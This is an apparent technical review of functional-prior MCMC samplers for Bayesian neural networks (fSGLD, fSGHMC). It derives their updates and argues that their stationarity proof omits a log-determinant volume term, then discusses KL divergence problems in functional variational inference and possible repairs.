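Wang and colleagues conclude that "principled function-space inference has always been possible and in use". Pezzetti and colleagues' sampler supports this because, despite the paper's title, its chain moves through reparametrised weights and targets the ordinary weight posterior. A sampler does not give better predictions merely because its equations contain $f$. It needs either a functional prior that describes the problem better than the one implied by the weight prior, or faster mixing for the same computation.

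The sampler could mix faster if all directions relaxed at similar rates. A linear model with noise variance $s^2$ relaxes towards its posterior at the rate $1 + k/s^2$ along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $k$. With $s^2 = 0.01$, a direction with $k = 1$ relaxes at a rate of 101 and one with $k = 0.001$ at a rate of 1.1. The fast direction limits the step size, so the slow one needs about a hundred times as many steps. Wang and colleagues warn that $JJ^\top$ may degenerate in very deep networks, which would make such imbalances worse. A different noise matrix could even out the rates, and it can be applied to the weights just as well as to the function values. Hron and colleagues' change of coordinates gives every direction of a linear model the same rate without changing the weight prior.

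## Functional SGLD and functional SGHMC

At AISTATS 2025, Wu and colleagues published functional SGLD (fSGLD) and functional SGHMC (fSGHMC), two samplers that use a functional prior. They abandoned the weight prior because, they argued, deep networks with Gaussian weights behave badly before any data are used, and nobody can express what they know about a function as a distribution over weights.

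### The case against Gaussian weight priors

A very wide ReLU network without biases illustrates the bad behaviour. Take two inputs of equal length, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their signals in one layer when the weights are random. One hidden layer later the correlation is

$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\right).$$

The correlation between two inputs at right angles rises from $\rho = 0$ to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two, 0.87 after ten and about 0.99 after fifty. A very deep random network of this kind therefore gives almost the same output for every input of a given length. The effect is mild with two hidden layers, the depth of Wu and colleagues' regression networks.

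Deep networks of moderate width also produce extreme values, because a unit's value depends on products of weights from all the layers below it. In 2019 Vladimirova and colleagues showed that the prior tails of ReLU units in layer $\ell$ fall off roughly like $\exp(-|x|^{2/\ell})$, which is Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second and heavier with each layer after that.

The second reason applies at any depth. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) points out that prior knowledge mostly concerns a function's outputs, such as their smoothness, periodicity or linearity. A modeller who knows that a signal repeats every 24 hours can use the kernel $\exp(-2\sin^2(\pi(x-x')/24)/\ell^2)$, and every function drawn from that Gaussian process will repeat every 24 hours. There is no obvious way to express the same knowledge as a distribution over the weights of a ReLU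 network.

Some researchers keep a weight prior but choose it by the functions it produces. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026), which infers unknown physical quantities from measurements and a differential equation, describes the usual weight prior as a frequent source of uncontrolled errors in the estimates. One of its methods trains the means and standard deviations of a weight prior until functions drawn from the prior behave like those of a chosen random process. Any gradient-based sampler can then use the trained prior, because it is still a distribution over weights. The study uses SGLD with repulsion between parallel chains.

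### The case for Gaussian weight priors

Kobialka and colleagues argue that the plain Gaussian prior is less arbitrary than it looks. It gives equal density to networks that differ only in the order of their units or in the signs of paired weights. A prior that was also unchanged by rescaling ReLU units would have to be proportional to $1/|w w'|$ for each pair of weights, which has infinite total mass.

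They also describe an effect they call prior conformity. Because large networks have so many directions in weight space that do not affect the fit, individual weights end up distributed much as they were under the prior. A modeller can therefore predict the prior's effect on the weights, but this gives little information about how smooth the function will be.

Their benchmarks are better evidence about predictive performance. The experiments compared ten sampling chains under a Gaussian weight prior with a deep ensemble of ten networks, using networks of about 700 weights on four small regression datasets. The chains had higher average test log-likelihood on all four datasets and lower error on three. On concrete strength, the log-likelihood was 0.04 for the chains and −0.51 for the ensemble. But on two datasets, the gain was about as large as the variation between the three train-test splits.

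They also compared methods at equal running time on an aerofoil noise dataset, where ten chains reached a log-likelihood of 0.77 and an ensemble of 125 networks reached 0.03. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10 with a small network of 76,106 weights. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 82.7% and log-likelihood from −0.534 to −0.515, while running time was 24% longer.

These results show that networks with a Gaussian weight prior can predict well. They don't show that a functional prior would do worse, because none of the competing methods used one. Sommer and Rügamer add that independent random starting weights also work well in ordinary training, which again suggests that the default is adequate, not that it is best.

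A weakness of functional priors is that someone must choose the kernel. The choice is easy for a daily signal, but no simple formula describes which photographs should get similar labels. Wu and colleagues fit the Gaussian process prior to the training data before sampling, with 100 passes for regression and 500 for image classification. This uses the data twice, in the prior and in the likelihood, and the type of kernel is the only outside knowledge left in the prior.

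### An energy for functions

Let $P_0$ be the functional prior and $\ell(f)$ the negative log-likelihood, as before, so that the function posterior is proportional to $e^{-\ell(f)}P_0$. Langevin dynamics needs a potential energy, but functions have no density whose negative log could supply one. Wu and colleagues use the Onsager–Machlup functional $I_0$ instead. For any two functions $f$ and $h$, it compares the probabilities of two small balls of equal radius:

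$$I_0(h) - I_0(f) = \lim_{r \to 0}\left[\log P_0(B_r(f)) - \log P_0(B_r(h))\right].$$

Here $B_r(f)$ is the set of functions within distance $r$ of $f$. For a single standard normal number, a narrow interval around 0 is 1.65 times as probable as an equally narrow one around 1, and $I_0(f) = f^2/2$ gives the same ratio, $e^{1/2}$. In finitely many dimensions, $I_0$ is the negative log density up to a constant. For a Gaussian process at $M$ measurement points, with mean vector $m$ and kernel matrix $K$, it is

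$$I_0(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}(f - m)^\top K^{-1}(f - m).$$

This energy averages $M/2$ for functions drawn from the prior, which is 20 for 40 points and 500 for 1,000. It grows without limit as points fill the input space, so a random draw from the Gaussian process has infinite energy under the usual kernels. $I_0$ is finite only for a smaller set of smoother functions. It still ranks those functions correctly, but $\exp(-I_0)$ is not a density in the ordinary sense.

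The likelihood barely changes within a very small ball, so the data multiply the ratio of two ball probabilities by the ratio of the likelihoods. The energy of the function posterior is therefore

$$U(f) = \ell(f) + I_0(f).$$

### From functions back to weights

A computer cannot simulate the Langevin equation over functions, $df = -\nabla U(f)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB$, because a function has a value at each of infinitely many inputs. The noise would also push $f$ in directions that no change of the weights can produce, so the result would no longer be a function that the network can compute.

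Wu and colleagues avoid both problems through their choice of noise matrix. They take $D = JJ^\top$, as in Wang and colleagues' equation for the function under ordinary weight sampling, and write

$$df = \left[-JJ^\top \nabla_f U(f) + \Delta f\right]dt + \sqrt{2}\,J\,dB.$$

The second drift term is printed as the Hessian of $f$, but the dimensions match only if it is the trace of the Hessian, the Laplacian $\Delta f$. The noise now enters $f$ only through $J$, so it can move the function only in directions that a change in the weights can produce.

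Suppose that the weights follow $dw = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dB$ with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ still unknown. Itô's lemma gives

$$df = \left(J\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\left[\sigma^\top H_f\,\sigma\right]\right)dt + J\sigma\,dB,$$

where $H_f$ holds the second derivatives of each output. Comparing this with the equation above determines the unknowns one at a time. The noise terms agree if $\sigma = \sqrt{2}\,I$. The trace term then equals $\Delta f$ and cancels the Laplacian on the other side, which leaves $J\mu = -JJ^\top \nabla_f U$. The choice $\mu = -J^\top \nabla_f U$ satisfies this, so

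$$dw = -J^\top \nabla_f\left[\ell(f) + I_0(f)\right]dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB.$$

This solution for $\mu$ is not unique, because adding any vector $v$ with $Jv = 0$ to the drift gives the same equation for $f$. Wu and colleagues take $v = 0$. They also offer a proof that the function posterior is stationary under these dynamics, and the proof depends on $\Delta f$ being the correction $\Gamma$ in Ma and colleagues' recipe.

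### The fSGLD algorithm

In practice the prior gradient comes from a finite set of measurement points, where the Gaussian process is an ordinary multivariate Gaussian. Write $f_M$ for the network's outputs at those points and $J_M$ for their Jacobian. The gradient of the log prior is

$$\nabla_{f_M} \log p_0(f_M) = -K^{-1}(f_M - m).$$

This gradient acts more strongly on rapid variation than on smooth variation. For example, suppose the function values at two points have prior variance 1 and correlation 0.61. If both values lie 1 above the mean, the gradient pushes each down with strength 0.62. If one lies 1 above and the other 1 below, it pushes each toward the mean with strength 2.5.

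One run of fSGLD for a network with one output goes as follows:

1. Choose a mean function and a kernel, fit the kernel's parameters if desired, and draw starting weights from a standard normal distribution.
2. Draw a random batch of $n$ training examples and a set of $M$ measurement points.
3. Run the network on both sets to get the outputs $f(x_i)$ and $f_M$.
4. Differentiate each log-likelihood with respect to its output and multiply by $N/n$. For Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ this gives $\frac{N}{n}\,(y_i - f(x_i))/s^2$.
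5. Solve the linear system $K a = f_M - m$. The gradient of the log prior is $-a$.
6. Backpropagate the vectors from steps 4 and 5 through the network, which multiplies them by the transposed Jacobians, and add the results to get a vector $g$ with one entry per weight.
7. Set $w \leftarrow w + \epsilon g + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi$ with fresh standard normal noise $\xi$.
8. Repeat from step 2. Discard the first part of the run, save weights at intervals after that, and average the saved networks' predictions.

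No step forms $J$ or $JJ^\top$ explicitly. Some kernel matrices have no inverse. For example, a linear kernel with one-dimensional inputs gives a matrix of rank at most 2, however many points there are. Software therefore usually adds a small constant to the diagonal of $K$.

Wu and colleagues choose the measurement points differently in each experiment. For a one-dimensional curve, they draw 40 points at random from a pool of the 20 training inputs and 40 extra inputs spread over the interval from −1 to 1. For regression, they use all the training inputs, or a random 1,000 if there are more than 1,000. For images, they draw 40 training images at each iteration, so the prior never acts directly on the network's outputs for images outside the training set.

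Their step size on the one-dimensional curve starts at 0.001 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 every 5,000 iterations. A run of 10,000 iterations covers 9.5 units of simulated time, and even an endless run would cover only 50. This schedule breaks Welling and Teh's condition that the step sizes must sum to infinity, which they need for convergence from any starting point.

### The same update with a different prior

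By the chain rule, multiplying an output gradient by the transposed Jacobian gives a weight gradient:

$$J_M^\top\,\nabla_{f_M} \log p_0(f_M) = \nabla_w \log p_0(f_M(w)).$$

The same holds for each likelihood term. The fSGLD update is therefore

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \epsilon\left(\nabla_w \log p_0(f_M(w_k)) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla_w \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w_k)\right) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi_k.$$

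This is ordinary SGLD with only the log weight prior $\log p(w)$ replaced, by $\log p_0(f_M(w))$. Wu and colleagues say that fSGLD uses information about the function while SGLD relies on the parameters alone. This overstates the difference, because the likelihood gradient in SGLD passes through the same Jacobian. Their later paper, *Bridging the Gap between Variational Inference and Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (Wu, Xuan and Lu, 2025), makes the connection clear by writing the weight equation as $dw = -\nabla_w U(f)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB$.

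The straight line $f(x) = w_1 + w_2 x$ shows what the new term does. Standard normal weights imply a Gaussian process with kernel $1 + xx'$. With that kernel and measurement points at 0 and 1,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -J_M^\top K^{-1} J_M\,w = -w.$$

This is the gradient of the standard normal weight prior, so here fSGLD and SGLD are the same algorithm. With a single measurement point at $x = 1$, the prior gradient for each weight is instead $-(w_1 + w_2)/2$. Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount leaves $f(1)$ unchanged, so the prior does not pull the weights back when noise moves them in that direction. Unlike a Gaussian weight prior, which acts in every direction, the functional prior acts only on weight changes that alter the outputs at the measurement points.

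The number of measurement points $M$ also affects the strength of the prior. The likelihood term is multiplied by $N/n$ to make up for the small batch, but the prior term has no such factor. If the points are far apart relative to the kernel's length scale, their function values are nearly independent, and doubling $M$ roughly doubles the total prior energy. If they are close together, extra points add little prior energy for a smooth function.

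### Functional SGHMC

To add momentum, Wu and colleagues pair the function $f(\cdot\,; w)$ with an auxiliary function $g(\cdot\,; z)$, where $z$ is a momentum vector with one entry per weight. The total energy is

$$H(f, g) = U(f) - \log p(g),$$

and $p(g)$ is the distribution that $g$ inherits from the Gaussian distribution of $z$. With $J_g$ for the Jacobian of $g$ with respect to $z$, their functional Hamiltonian equations are

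$$df = -J J_g^\top\,\nabla_g \log p(g)\,dt, \qquad dg = -J_g J^\top\,\nabla_f U(f)\,dt.$$

There is no noise yet, so the ordinary chain rule $df = J\,dw$, $dg = J_g\,dz$ is enough to read off equations for the weights and the momentum:

$$dw = -J_g^\top\,\nabla_g \log p(g)\,dt, \qquad dz = -J^\top\,\nabla_f U(f)\,dt.$$

The minibatch version adds friction $C$ and matching noise to the momentum:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \epsilon J_g^\top \nabla_g \log p(g_k),$$

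$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \epsilon J^\top \nabla_f \tilde U(f_k) + \epsilon C J_g^\top \nabla_g \log p(g_k) + \sqrt{2C\epsilon}\;\xi_k.$$

Here $\tilde U$ is the energy with the likelihood estimated from a batch and the prior from measurement points, as in fSGLD. The injected noise has variance $2C\epsilon$, with nothing subtracted for the minibatch noise, so the chain samples at a somewhat higher temperature than intended, as SGHMC does with $\hat B = 0$.

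The chain rule simplifies this sampler too. The term $J^\top \nabla_f \tilde U$ is the weight gradient $\nabla_w \tilde U(f(w))$, and $J_g^\top \nabla_g \log p(g)$ is the momentum gradient $\nabla_z \log p(g(z))$. Wu and colleagues give no formula for $g$ or $p(g)$. In the simplest choice, $g$ is $z$ itself, so $J_g = I$ and $\nabla_z \log p(z) = -M^{-1}z$, where $M$ is now the mass matrix. The updates become

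$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \epsilon M^{-1} z_k, \qquad z_{k+1} = z_k - \epsilon \nabla_w \tilde U(f(w_k)) - \epsilon C M^{-1} z_k + \sqrt{2C\epsilon}\;\xi_k,$$

which is SGHMC with the log weight prior replaced by the log functional prior at the measurement points.

Any one-to-one linear $g$ gives the same result. A nonlinear $g$ does not, because the density of $g$ then contains a determinant of $J_g$ that varies with $z$, and its gradient would appear in both updates. The pseudocode also draws a fresh $z$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, M)$ before each series of inner steps. This redraw preserves the distribution proportional to $\exp(-H)$ if the kinetic energy is quadratic in $z$, which again suggests the simple choice of $g$. With that choice, the auxiliary function adds nothing to the algorithm beyond the usual momentum.

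The printed update computes the gradient at the old weights $w_k$, while Chen and colleagues' SGHMC uses the new ones. On a standard normal target with unit mass, the old-weights version is stable only if the friction $C$ exceeds $\epsilon$. With smaller friction, plain Euler steps add more energy than friction removes.

### Running cost

Unlike SGLD, fSGLD must run the network forwards and backwards on the measurement points, and build and solve a linear system of size $M$. Solving the system takes on the order of $M^3$ operations, which is negligible for 40 points but noticeable for 1,000. If the measurement points are fixed, $K$ needs to be factorised only once per run.

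Wu and colleagues report the time per iteration on the one-dimensional curve, a small regression dataset about yachts, and MNIST with a ResNet-18. They also timed two functional variational methods, which use optimisation to fit a simpler distribution to the function posterior. FBNN, by Sun and colleagues (2019), estimates the difference between the fitted distribution and the prior at finite sets of inputs. IFBNN is an earlier method by Wu and colleagues (2023).

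| Seconds per iteration | SGLD | fSGLD | SGHMC | fSGHMC | IFBNN | FBNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.0016 | 0.0044 | 0.0023 | 0.0051 | 0.0094 | 0.129 |
| Yacht | 0.0025 | 0.0045 | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.0075 | 0.114 |
| MNIST | 4 | 5.83 | 10.95 | 13.64 | 6.81 | 23.25 |

The functional prior makes an iteration 1.8 to 2.8 times as long on the two small problems and 46% longer for fSGLD on MNIST. An MNIST iteration takes four seconds, which is far too long for a single batch of 125 images, so it probably means a full pass of 480 batches. If each batch comes with 40 measurement points, the network processes 32% more images, which accounts for most of the extra time on MNIST. Fitting the Gaussian process beforehand took 1 second on the small problems and 3 seconds on MNIST.

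Wu and colleagues describe their samplers as only slightly slower than the weight-space versions and much faster than functional variational inference. The comparison with the weight-space versions is fair for MNIST but not for the small problems. The claim about functional variational inference holds against FBNN, which took 4 to 29 times as long as fSGLD. However, fSGLD's advantage over IFBNN on MNIST is only 14%, and fSGHMC was slower than IFBNN on two of the three tasks, taking almost six times as long on the yacht data.

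Time per iteration also doesn't show how many iterations the sampler needs. Wu and colleagues plot the log posterior against the iteration number for networks of 10,401 and 141 weights. It levels off within 2,000 and 500 iterations respectively, about as fast as for SGLD, and they take this as a sign of rapid mixing. But a level curve shows only that the chain has reached a region of typical energy, and a chain stuck near one peak produces the same curve. In the 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues list slow mixing in high-dimensional models and heavy computation as weaknesses of functional MCMC.

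They address this by alternating sampling with functional variational inference. The variational stage quickly moves a Gaussian over weights to a region of high probability. An fSGLD stage then starts from a draw of that Gaussian and explores without assuming the posterior has a particular shape. The next variational stage needs a distribution with an explicit formula, which a set of samples doesn't provide, so an intermediate stage learns an invertible map from the old Gaussian's functions to the sampled ones. In the simplest version, the map shifts each output by the value of a second neural network and rescales it by a single number. On the regression datasets they run five alternating stages of 400 iterations each, which matches the 2,000 iterations of plain fSGLD, not counting the training of the maps.

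## Which distribution functional SGLD samples

Wu and colleagues state in the abstract of their AISTATS paper that the function posterior is the stationary distribution of their functional dynamics. They give a short proof in the appendix of their preprint and repeat it in the 2025 paper to justify combining fSGLD with variational inference. The proof puts the equation for $f$ into the form of Ma and colleagues' recipe, so checking it requires only differentiation.

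### The proof and its correction term

The proof takes the function $f$ as the state and $U(f)$ as the target energy. It sets $D = JJ^\top$, $Q = 0$ and $\Gamma = \Delta f$, the second-derivative term from Itô's lemma. By Ma and colleagues' theorem, $\exp(-U(f))$ would then be stationary.

That theorem concerns vectors with finitely many entries, whereas $f$ has a value at every input. We can easily resolve this by letting $f$ stand for the outputs at a finite set of points that includes the training inputs.

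The recipe also requires $D$ to depend only on the state, which here is the function. But the kernel $JJ^\top$ depends on the weights, and two weight vectors that give the same function can have different kernels, as the ReLU weight pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ do. The proof therefore covers only networks in which all weight vectors that give the same function also give the same kernel. The simplest case is a one-to-one map from weights to functions.

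Even there, the choice of $\Gamma$ is wrong. The recipe requires $\Gamma_i = \sum_j \partial D_{ij} / \partial f_j$. The proof prints this formula and then sets $\Gamma = \Delta f$ without working out the derivatives. With one weight and an increasing function $f(w)$, $D = f'(w)^2$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dD}{df} = \frac{1}{f'(w)}\,\frac{d}{dw} f'(w)^2 = 2f''(w).$$

Itô's lemma supplies only $f''(w)$, half of what the recipe requires. With as many outputs as weights and a one-to-one map, the product rule gives

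$$\Gamma = \Delta f + J\,\nabla_w \log |\det J|.$$

The proof leaves out the second term, which is zero when $\det J$ is constant. The proposition therefore holds for a model that is linear in its weights and has as many independent outputs as weights.

### The distribution the sampler draws from

The weights follow $dw = -\nabla_w U(f(w))\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB$, which is an ordinary Langevin equation. By the flux argument, its stationary density over weights is proportional to $\exp(-U(f(w)))$, provided that this has a finite integral. The functions then follow the pushforward,

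$$p(f) \propto \exp(-U(f))\,V_0(f),$$

where $V_0$ is the volume factor with the weight prior replaced by the constant 1. For one weight, $V_0 = 1/|f'(w)|$. The sampler therefore favours functions that occupy a lot of weight space, on top of whatever the functional prior favours.

The size of the error is easy to see in the model $f = e^w$. Let the target be the Gamma(2, 1) distribution, whose density is $f e^{-f}$ for positive $f$, so that $U = f - \log f$. In terms of the weight, $U = e^w - w$, and the sampler follows

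$$dw = (1 - e^w)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB.$$

Once the chain is stationary, its average drift must be zero, so the mean of $f = e^w$ is 1, whereas the target mean is 2. Dividing the target density $f e^{-f}$ by $f' = f$ gives the chain's stationary density, $e^{-f}$, which is the exponential distribution with mean 1. The probability of a value above 4 is 0.018 under this distribution and 0.092 under the target.

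Adding $\log |f'(w)| = w$ to the log density corrects the sampler. The drift becomes $2 - e^w$, the mean of $f$ becomes 2, and $f$ has the correct density, $f^2 e^{-f} / f = f e^{-f}$.

Because $V_0$ does not depend on the labels, the error has the same effect as a different prior, and informative data can outweigh it. Suppose $f$ is the rate of an exponential distribution, its prior is Gamma(2, 1), and 100 observations have an average of 1. The correct posterior is then Gamma(102, 101), with mean 1.01. The sampler draws from Gamma(101, 101), with mean 1.00. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the difference hardly matters. For a network, the data outweigh the error only near the training inputs. Further away, the prior determines the width of the predictions, so the error affects the width too.

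The proposition is correct under another definition of volume. In the 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues describe $I_0$ as the negative log density of the functional prior relative to a "Hausdorff/Riemannian measure". If this means volume measured by the weights, so that an interval $df$ has volume $df/|f'|$, then $\Delta f$ is the right correction. But the prior density relative to that volume is $|f'|$ times the ordinary density, so the log prior must include $\log |f'|$. The algorithm uses the ordinary Gaussian gradient $-K^{-1}(f_M - m)$, which omits the gradient of that term.

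Momentum does not remove the error. With one weight and the auxiliary function $g = z$, the recipe requires a term $f''/f'$ in the equation for $z$, because $Q$ contains $f'$ and so varies with position. Wu and colleagues' functional Hamiltonian equations omit this term, which is the derivative of $\log |f'|$. fSGLD omits the same derivative, so fSGHMC and fSGLD have the same stationary density over weights.

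### Weights without a stationary distribution

For ordinary networks, the integral of $\exp(-U(f(w)))$ over the weights is infinite. A hidden unit that contributes $a \tanh(b^\top x + c)$ to the output changes it by at most 0.01 when $|a| \leq 0.01$, whatever $b$ and $c$ are. If all the other weights stay within a bounded range that gives reasonable outputs, the energy stays below some constant while $b$ and $c$ range over an unbounded space, so the integral is infinite.

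A ReLU unit's output is unbounded, but the argument still works if the permitted range of $a$ shrinks like $1/\|(b, c)\|$. The integral of this range over $(b, c)$ diverges in any number of dimensions. The region where a ReLU unit is off at every training and measurement point also has infinite volume, because the unit's output weight can take any value.

The Gaussian weight prior in ordinary SGLD keeps the weights from drifting without bound. Without this prior, no probability distribution over the weights is stationary. The distribution over functions might still converge, as in Wang and colleagues' torus example, but not necessarily to the target. In a network with one tanh unit, for example, large input weights make the unit output $-1$ or $1$ at nearly all the evaluated inputs, so the gradient for those weights is almost zero. Over an unlimited run, the input weights drift without bound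 and the unit becomes a hard step.

Practical runs are much too short for that. Wu and colleagues' run on the one-dimensional curve simulates 9.5 units of time. In that time, noise adds a variance of 19 to a weight that no gradient acts on, so its standard deviation grows from 1 to about 4.5. The standard normal starting weights and the early stop therefore take the place of the missing weight prior, and a run ten times as long would change this effective prior.

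### How measurement points change the prior

The choice of measurement points can change the distribution even when the volume factor is constant. Let $f(x) = wx$ have a single weight, and suppose that there are no data. At measurement points $x_1, \dots, x_M$, a zero-mean Gaussian process with kernel matrix $K$ gives the weight density

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\, \mathbf{x}^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{x}\right), \qquad \mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_M)^\top,$$

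so the variance of $w$ is $1/(\mathbf{x}^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{x})$. A white-noise prior gives every input an independent standard normal value, so $K$ is the identity. Points 1 and 2 then give a variance of $1/(1 + 4) = 1/5$, and points 1, 2 and 3 give $1/(1 + 4 + 9) = 1/14$. The table compares this prior with three others.

| Kernel $k(x, x')$ | Points 1, 2 | Points 1, 1.5, 2 | Points 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
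| White noise | 0.200 | 0.138 | 0.071 |
| $\exp(-(x - x')^2/2)$ | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.106 |
| $\min(x, x')$ (Brownian motion) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| $xx'$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under white noise, the variance shrinks towards zero as points accumulate. Under the smooth kernel in the second row, an extra point at 1.5 reduces it less. Straight lines have finite energy under Brownian motion, and points between existing ones then add nothing, though a point further out still does. Only the last kernel, which is the implied functional prior of $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, gives an answer that does not depend on the points. (Its matrix has no inverse, so the entry is the limit for a tiny constant added to the diagonal.)

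Wu and colleagues' algorithm draws a new set of measurement points at every step. With small steps, the chain follows the average of the prior gradients, so its energy is the average of the individual sets' energies. If the sampler uses the sets $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{1, 2, 3\}$ equally often under white noise, the average precision is $(5 + 14)/2 = 9.5$ and the variance of $w$ is 0.105. An equal mixture of the two distributions would have a variance of 0.136.

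Redrawing the points removes the dependence on one set, but not on the number of points or on how the sampler picks them. It can also hide structure in the kernel. If a kernel gives 40 randomly chosen photographs near-zero covariances, $K$ is close to diagonal in every draw, and the Gaussian process prior reduces to a squared penalty on the outputs at the training images. Redrawing also adds gradient noise, which widens the distribution as minibatch noise does.

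### Gaussian processes and finite networks

The function posterior itself is a problematic target. The outputs of $f(x) = wx$ at inputs 1 and 2 are $(w, 2w)$, which lie on one line in the plane for every $w$. A two-dimensional Gaussian with an invertible covariance gives every line probability zero. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt et al., 2020) extends this argument to parametric models in general. The outputs of a network with $d$ weights at $d + 1$ inputs lie on a surface of at most $d$ dimensions, and a Gaussian process whose kernel matrices are all invertible gives that surface probability zero.

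Such a prior gives probability zero to the set of functions that the network can compute, and by Bayes' rule the function posterior does too. No sampler that moves through the weights can therefore have this posterior as its stationary distribution. This objection is independent of the missing term in $\Gamma$. Networks can still approximate Gaussian processes well, just as there is a fraction arbitrarily close to every real number even though fractions have probability zero under a normal distribution.

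There need not be a conflict when there are few measurement points. The network for the one-dimensional curve has 10,401 weights and its measurement points come from a pool of 60 inputs, so it has more than enough weights to produce any 60 outputs. The regression experiments are different. In the yacht dataset, 277 of the 308 examples are used for training, and all 277 serve as measurement points. The network has 141 weights by Wu and colleagues' count, so its outputs lie on a surface of at most 141 dimensions in a 277-dimensional space.

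Wu and colleagues justify the Gaussian process prior by pointing out that very wide networks converge to one. The kernel of that limit depends on the architecture and the weight prior. Their regression experiments instead use a squared-exponential kernel fitted to the training data, so the limit does not support their choice.

### Functional variational inference

The same mismatch is better known from variational inference, where it makes the objective infinite. Functional variational inference chooses a distribution $q$ over weights and adjusts it by gradient steps to maximise

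$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(D \mid f)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[Q \,\|\, P_0\right],$$

where $Q$ is the pushforward of $q$. The first term rewards functions that fit the data, and the second penalises distance from the functional prior. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the FBNN method, shows that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the largest value, over all finite sets of measurement points, of the KL divergence between their outputs there. It warns that the result may be infinite if the prior gives the network's functions probability zero.

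Burt and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions over functions defined by a Bayesian neural network and by a Gaussian process with invertible kernel matrices is infinite in both directions. In their experiments, redrawing the measurement points did better than keeping them fixed, but every approximation overfitted to some extent.

The divergence is finite if the prior is the implied functional prior of the same network. The KL divergence between the two distributions over functions is then at most that between the distributions over weights, because mapping weights to functions can only discard information. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) builds on this fact, but its method cannot choose the prior directly over functions. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational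 Inference in Bayesian neural networks*, object that the method therefore inherits the difficulties of weight priors. They add that rounding errors cause instability even when the divergence is finite in theory.

Cinquin and Bamler keep the Gaussian process prior and change the divergence. They replace the network by its linear approximation around the mean weights, which makes its outputs Gaussian. Before computing the KL divergence, they add $\gamma M$ to the diagonal of both covariance matrices, where $M$ is the number of measurement points and $\gamma > 0$.

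The effect is visible for $f(x) = wx$ with $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1/5)$, a white-noise prior and points 1 and 2. The network's covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and the zero makes the ordinary KL divergence infinite. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the network's eigenvalues become 1.02 and 0.02, both prior eigenvalues become 1.02, and the divergence is 1.48. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the divergence is 3.76. The objective is finite, and its estimate converges with an error of order $1/M$. But the weight on directions in which the network cannot vary depends on $\gamma$, and for this prior the divergence grows without limit as $\gamma$ shrinks.

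Another remedy is to use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance between a point mass at 0 and a standard normal distribution is finite, although their KL divergence is infinite. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic) uses this distance between Gaussian distributions over functions. According to Cinquin and Bamler, the method uses a neural network only for the mean of a Gaussian process.

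Because of these problems with the KL divergence, Wu and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance in the variational stage of their 2025 method. The sampling stage still uses fSGLD. In a footnote, they assume "without loss of generality" that every set of functions with positive probability under the network's distribution also has positive probability under the prior. This is false for a finite network and a squared-exponential kernel. An MCMC sampler never computes the infinite divergence, because it needs only gradients at finitely many points, but the mismatch still appears in the shrinking variances in the table above.

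### Repairs

Adding the missing determinant is the most direct repair. When there are at least as many outputs as weights and different weights give different outputs, the log density over weights becomes

$$-U(f(w)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(J^\top J\right).$$

The sign is opposite to that in the objective of Qiu and colleagues, who start from a density over weights and want one over functions. The singular weights, which their objective rewards infinitely, therefore have zero density here, but they can still obstruct mixing. For $f = w^3$, the corrected weight density is proportional to $w^2$ near zero, and a continuous Langevin path never crosses $w = 0$. A chain that starts at positive function values can therefore reach negative ones only if a finite step jumps over zero.

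The determinant also takes a lot of computation. Qiu and colleagues estimate order $SKP^2$ operations for $S$ inputs, $K$ outputs and $P$ weights, which is about $5 \times 10^{16}$ per step for 40 images and a ResNet-18. Adding a small constant to the diagonal lets us compute the same determinant, up to a known factor, from the smaller matrix $JJ^\top$ in about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations. The sampler also needs the determinant's gradient, which involves second derivatives of the network.

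Their faster substitute, which replaces the log determinant with a sum of eigenvalues, is not safe for the sampler. With the sign reversed, it raises the density where the function is more sensitive to the weights, instead of lowering it. For $f = ab$, the sum is $a^2 + b^2$, which grows without limit along the weights that give the same function, so the density grows exponentially there. Even the exact determinant does not fix the usual case of fewer outputs than weights, where infinitely many weight vectors give the same outputs.

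Dividing by the implied functional prior handles that case. Keep a proper weight prior $p(w)$, let $V(f_M)$ be the density it implies at the measurement points, which should include the training inputs, and sample from

$$p(D \mid w)\; p(w)\; \frac{p_0(f_M(w))}{V(f_M(w))}.$$

The weights that give a particular $f_M$ have total prior density $V(f_M)$. This cancels the denominator and leaves exactly the likelihood times the functional prior, provided only that the network can produce every $f_M$ to which the functional prior gives positive density. The total mass is finite. The weight prior still determines how the network behaves between the measurement points. In the model $f = e^w$, the ratio $p(w)/V(f)$ is $f'(w)$, so dividing by $V(f)$ restores the missing determinant.

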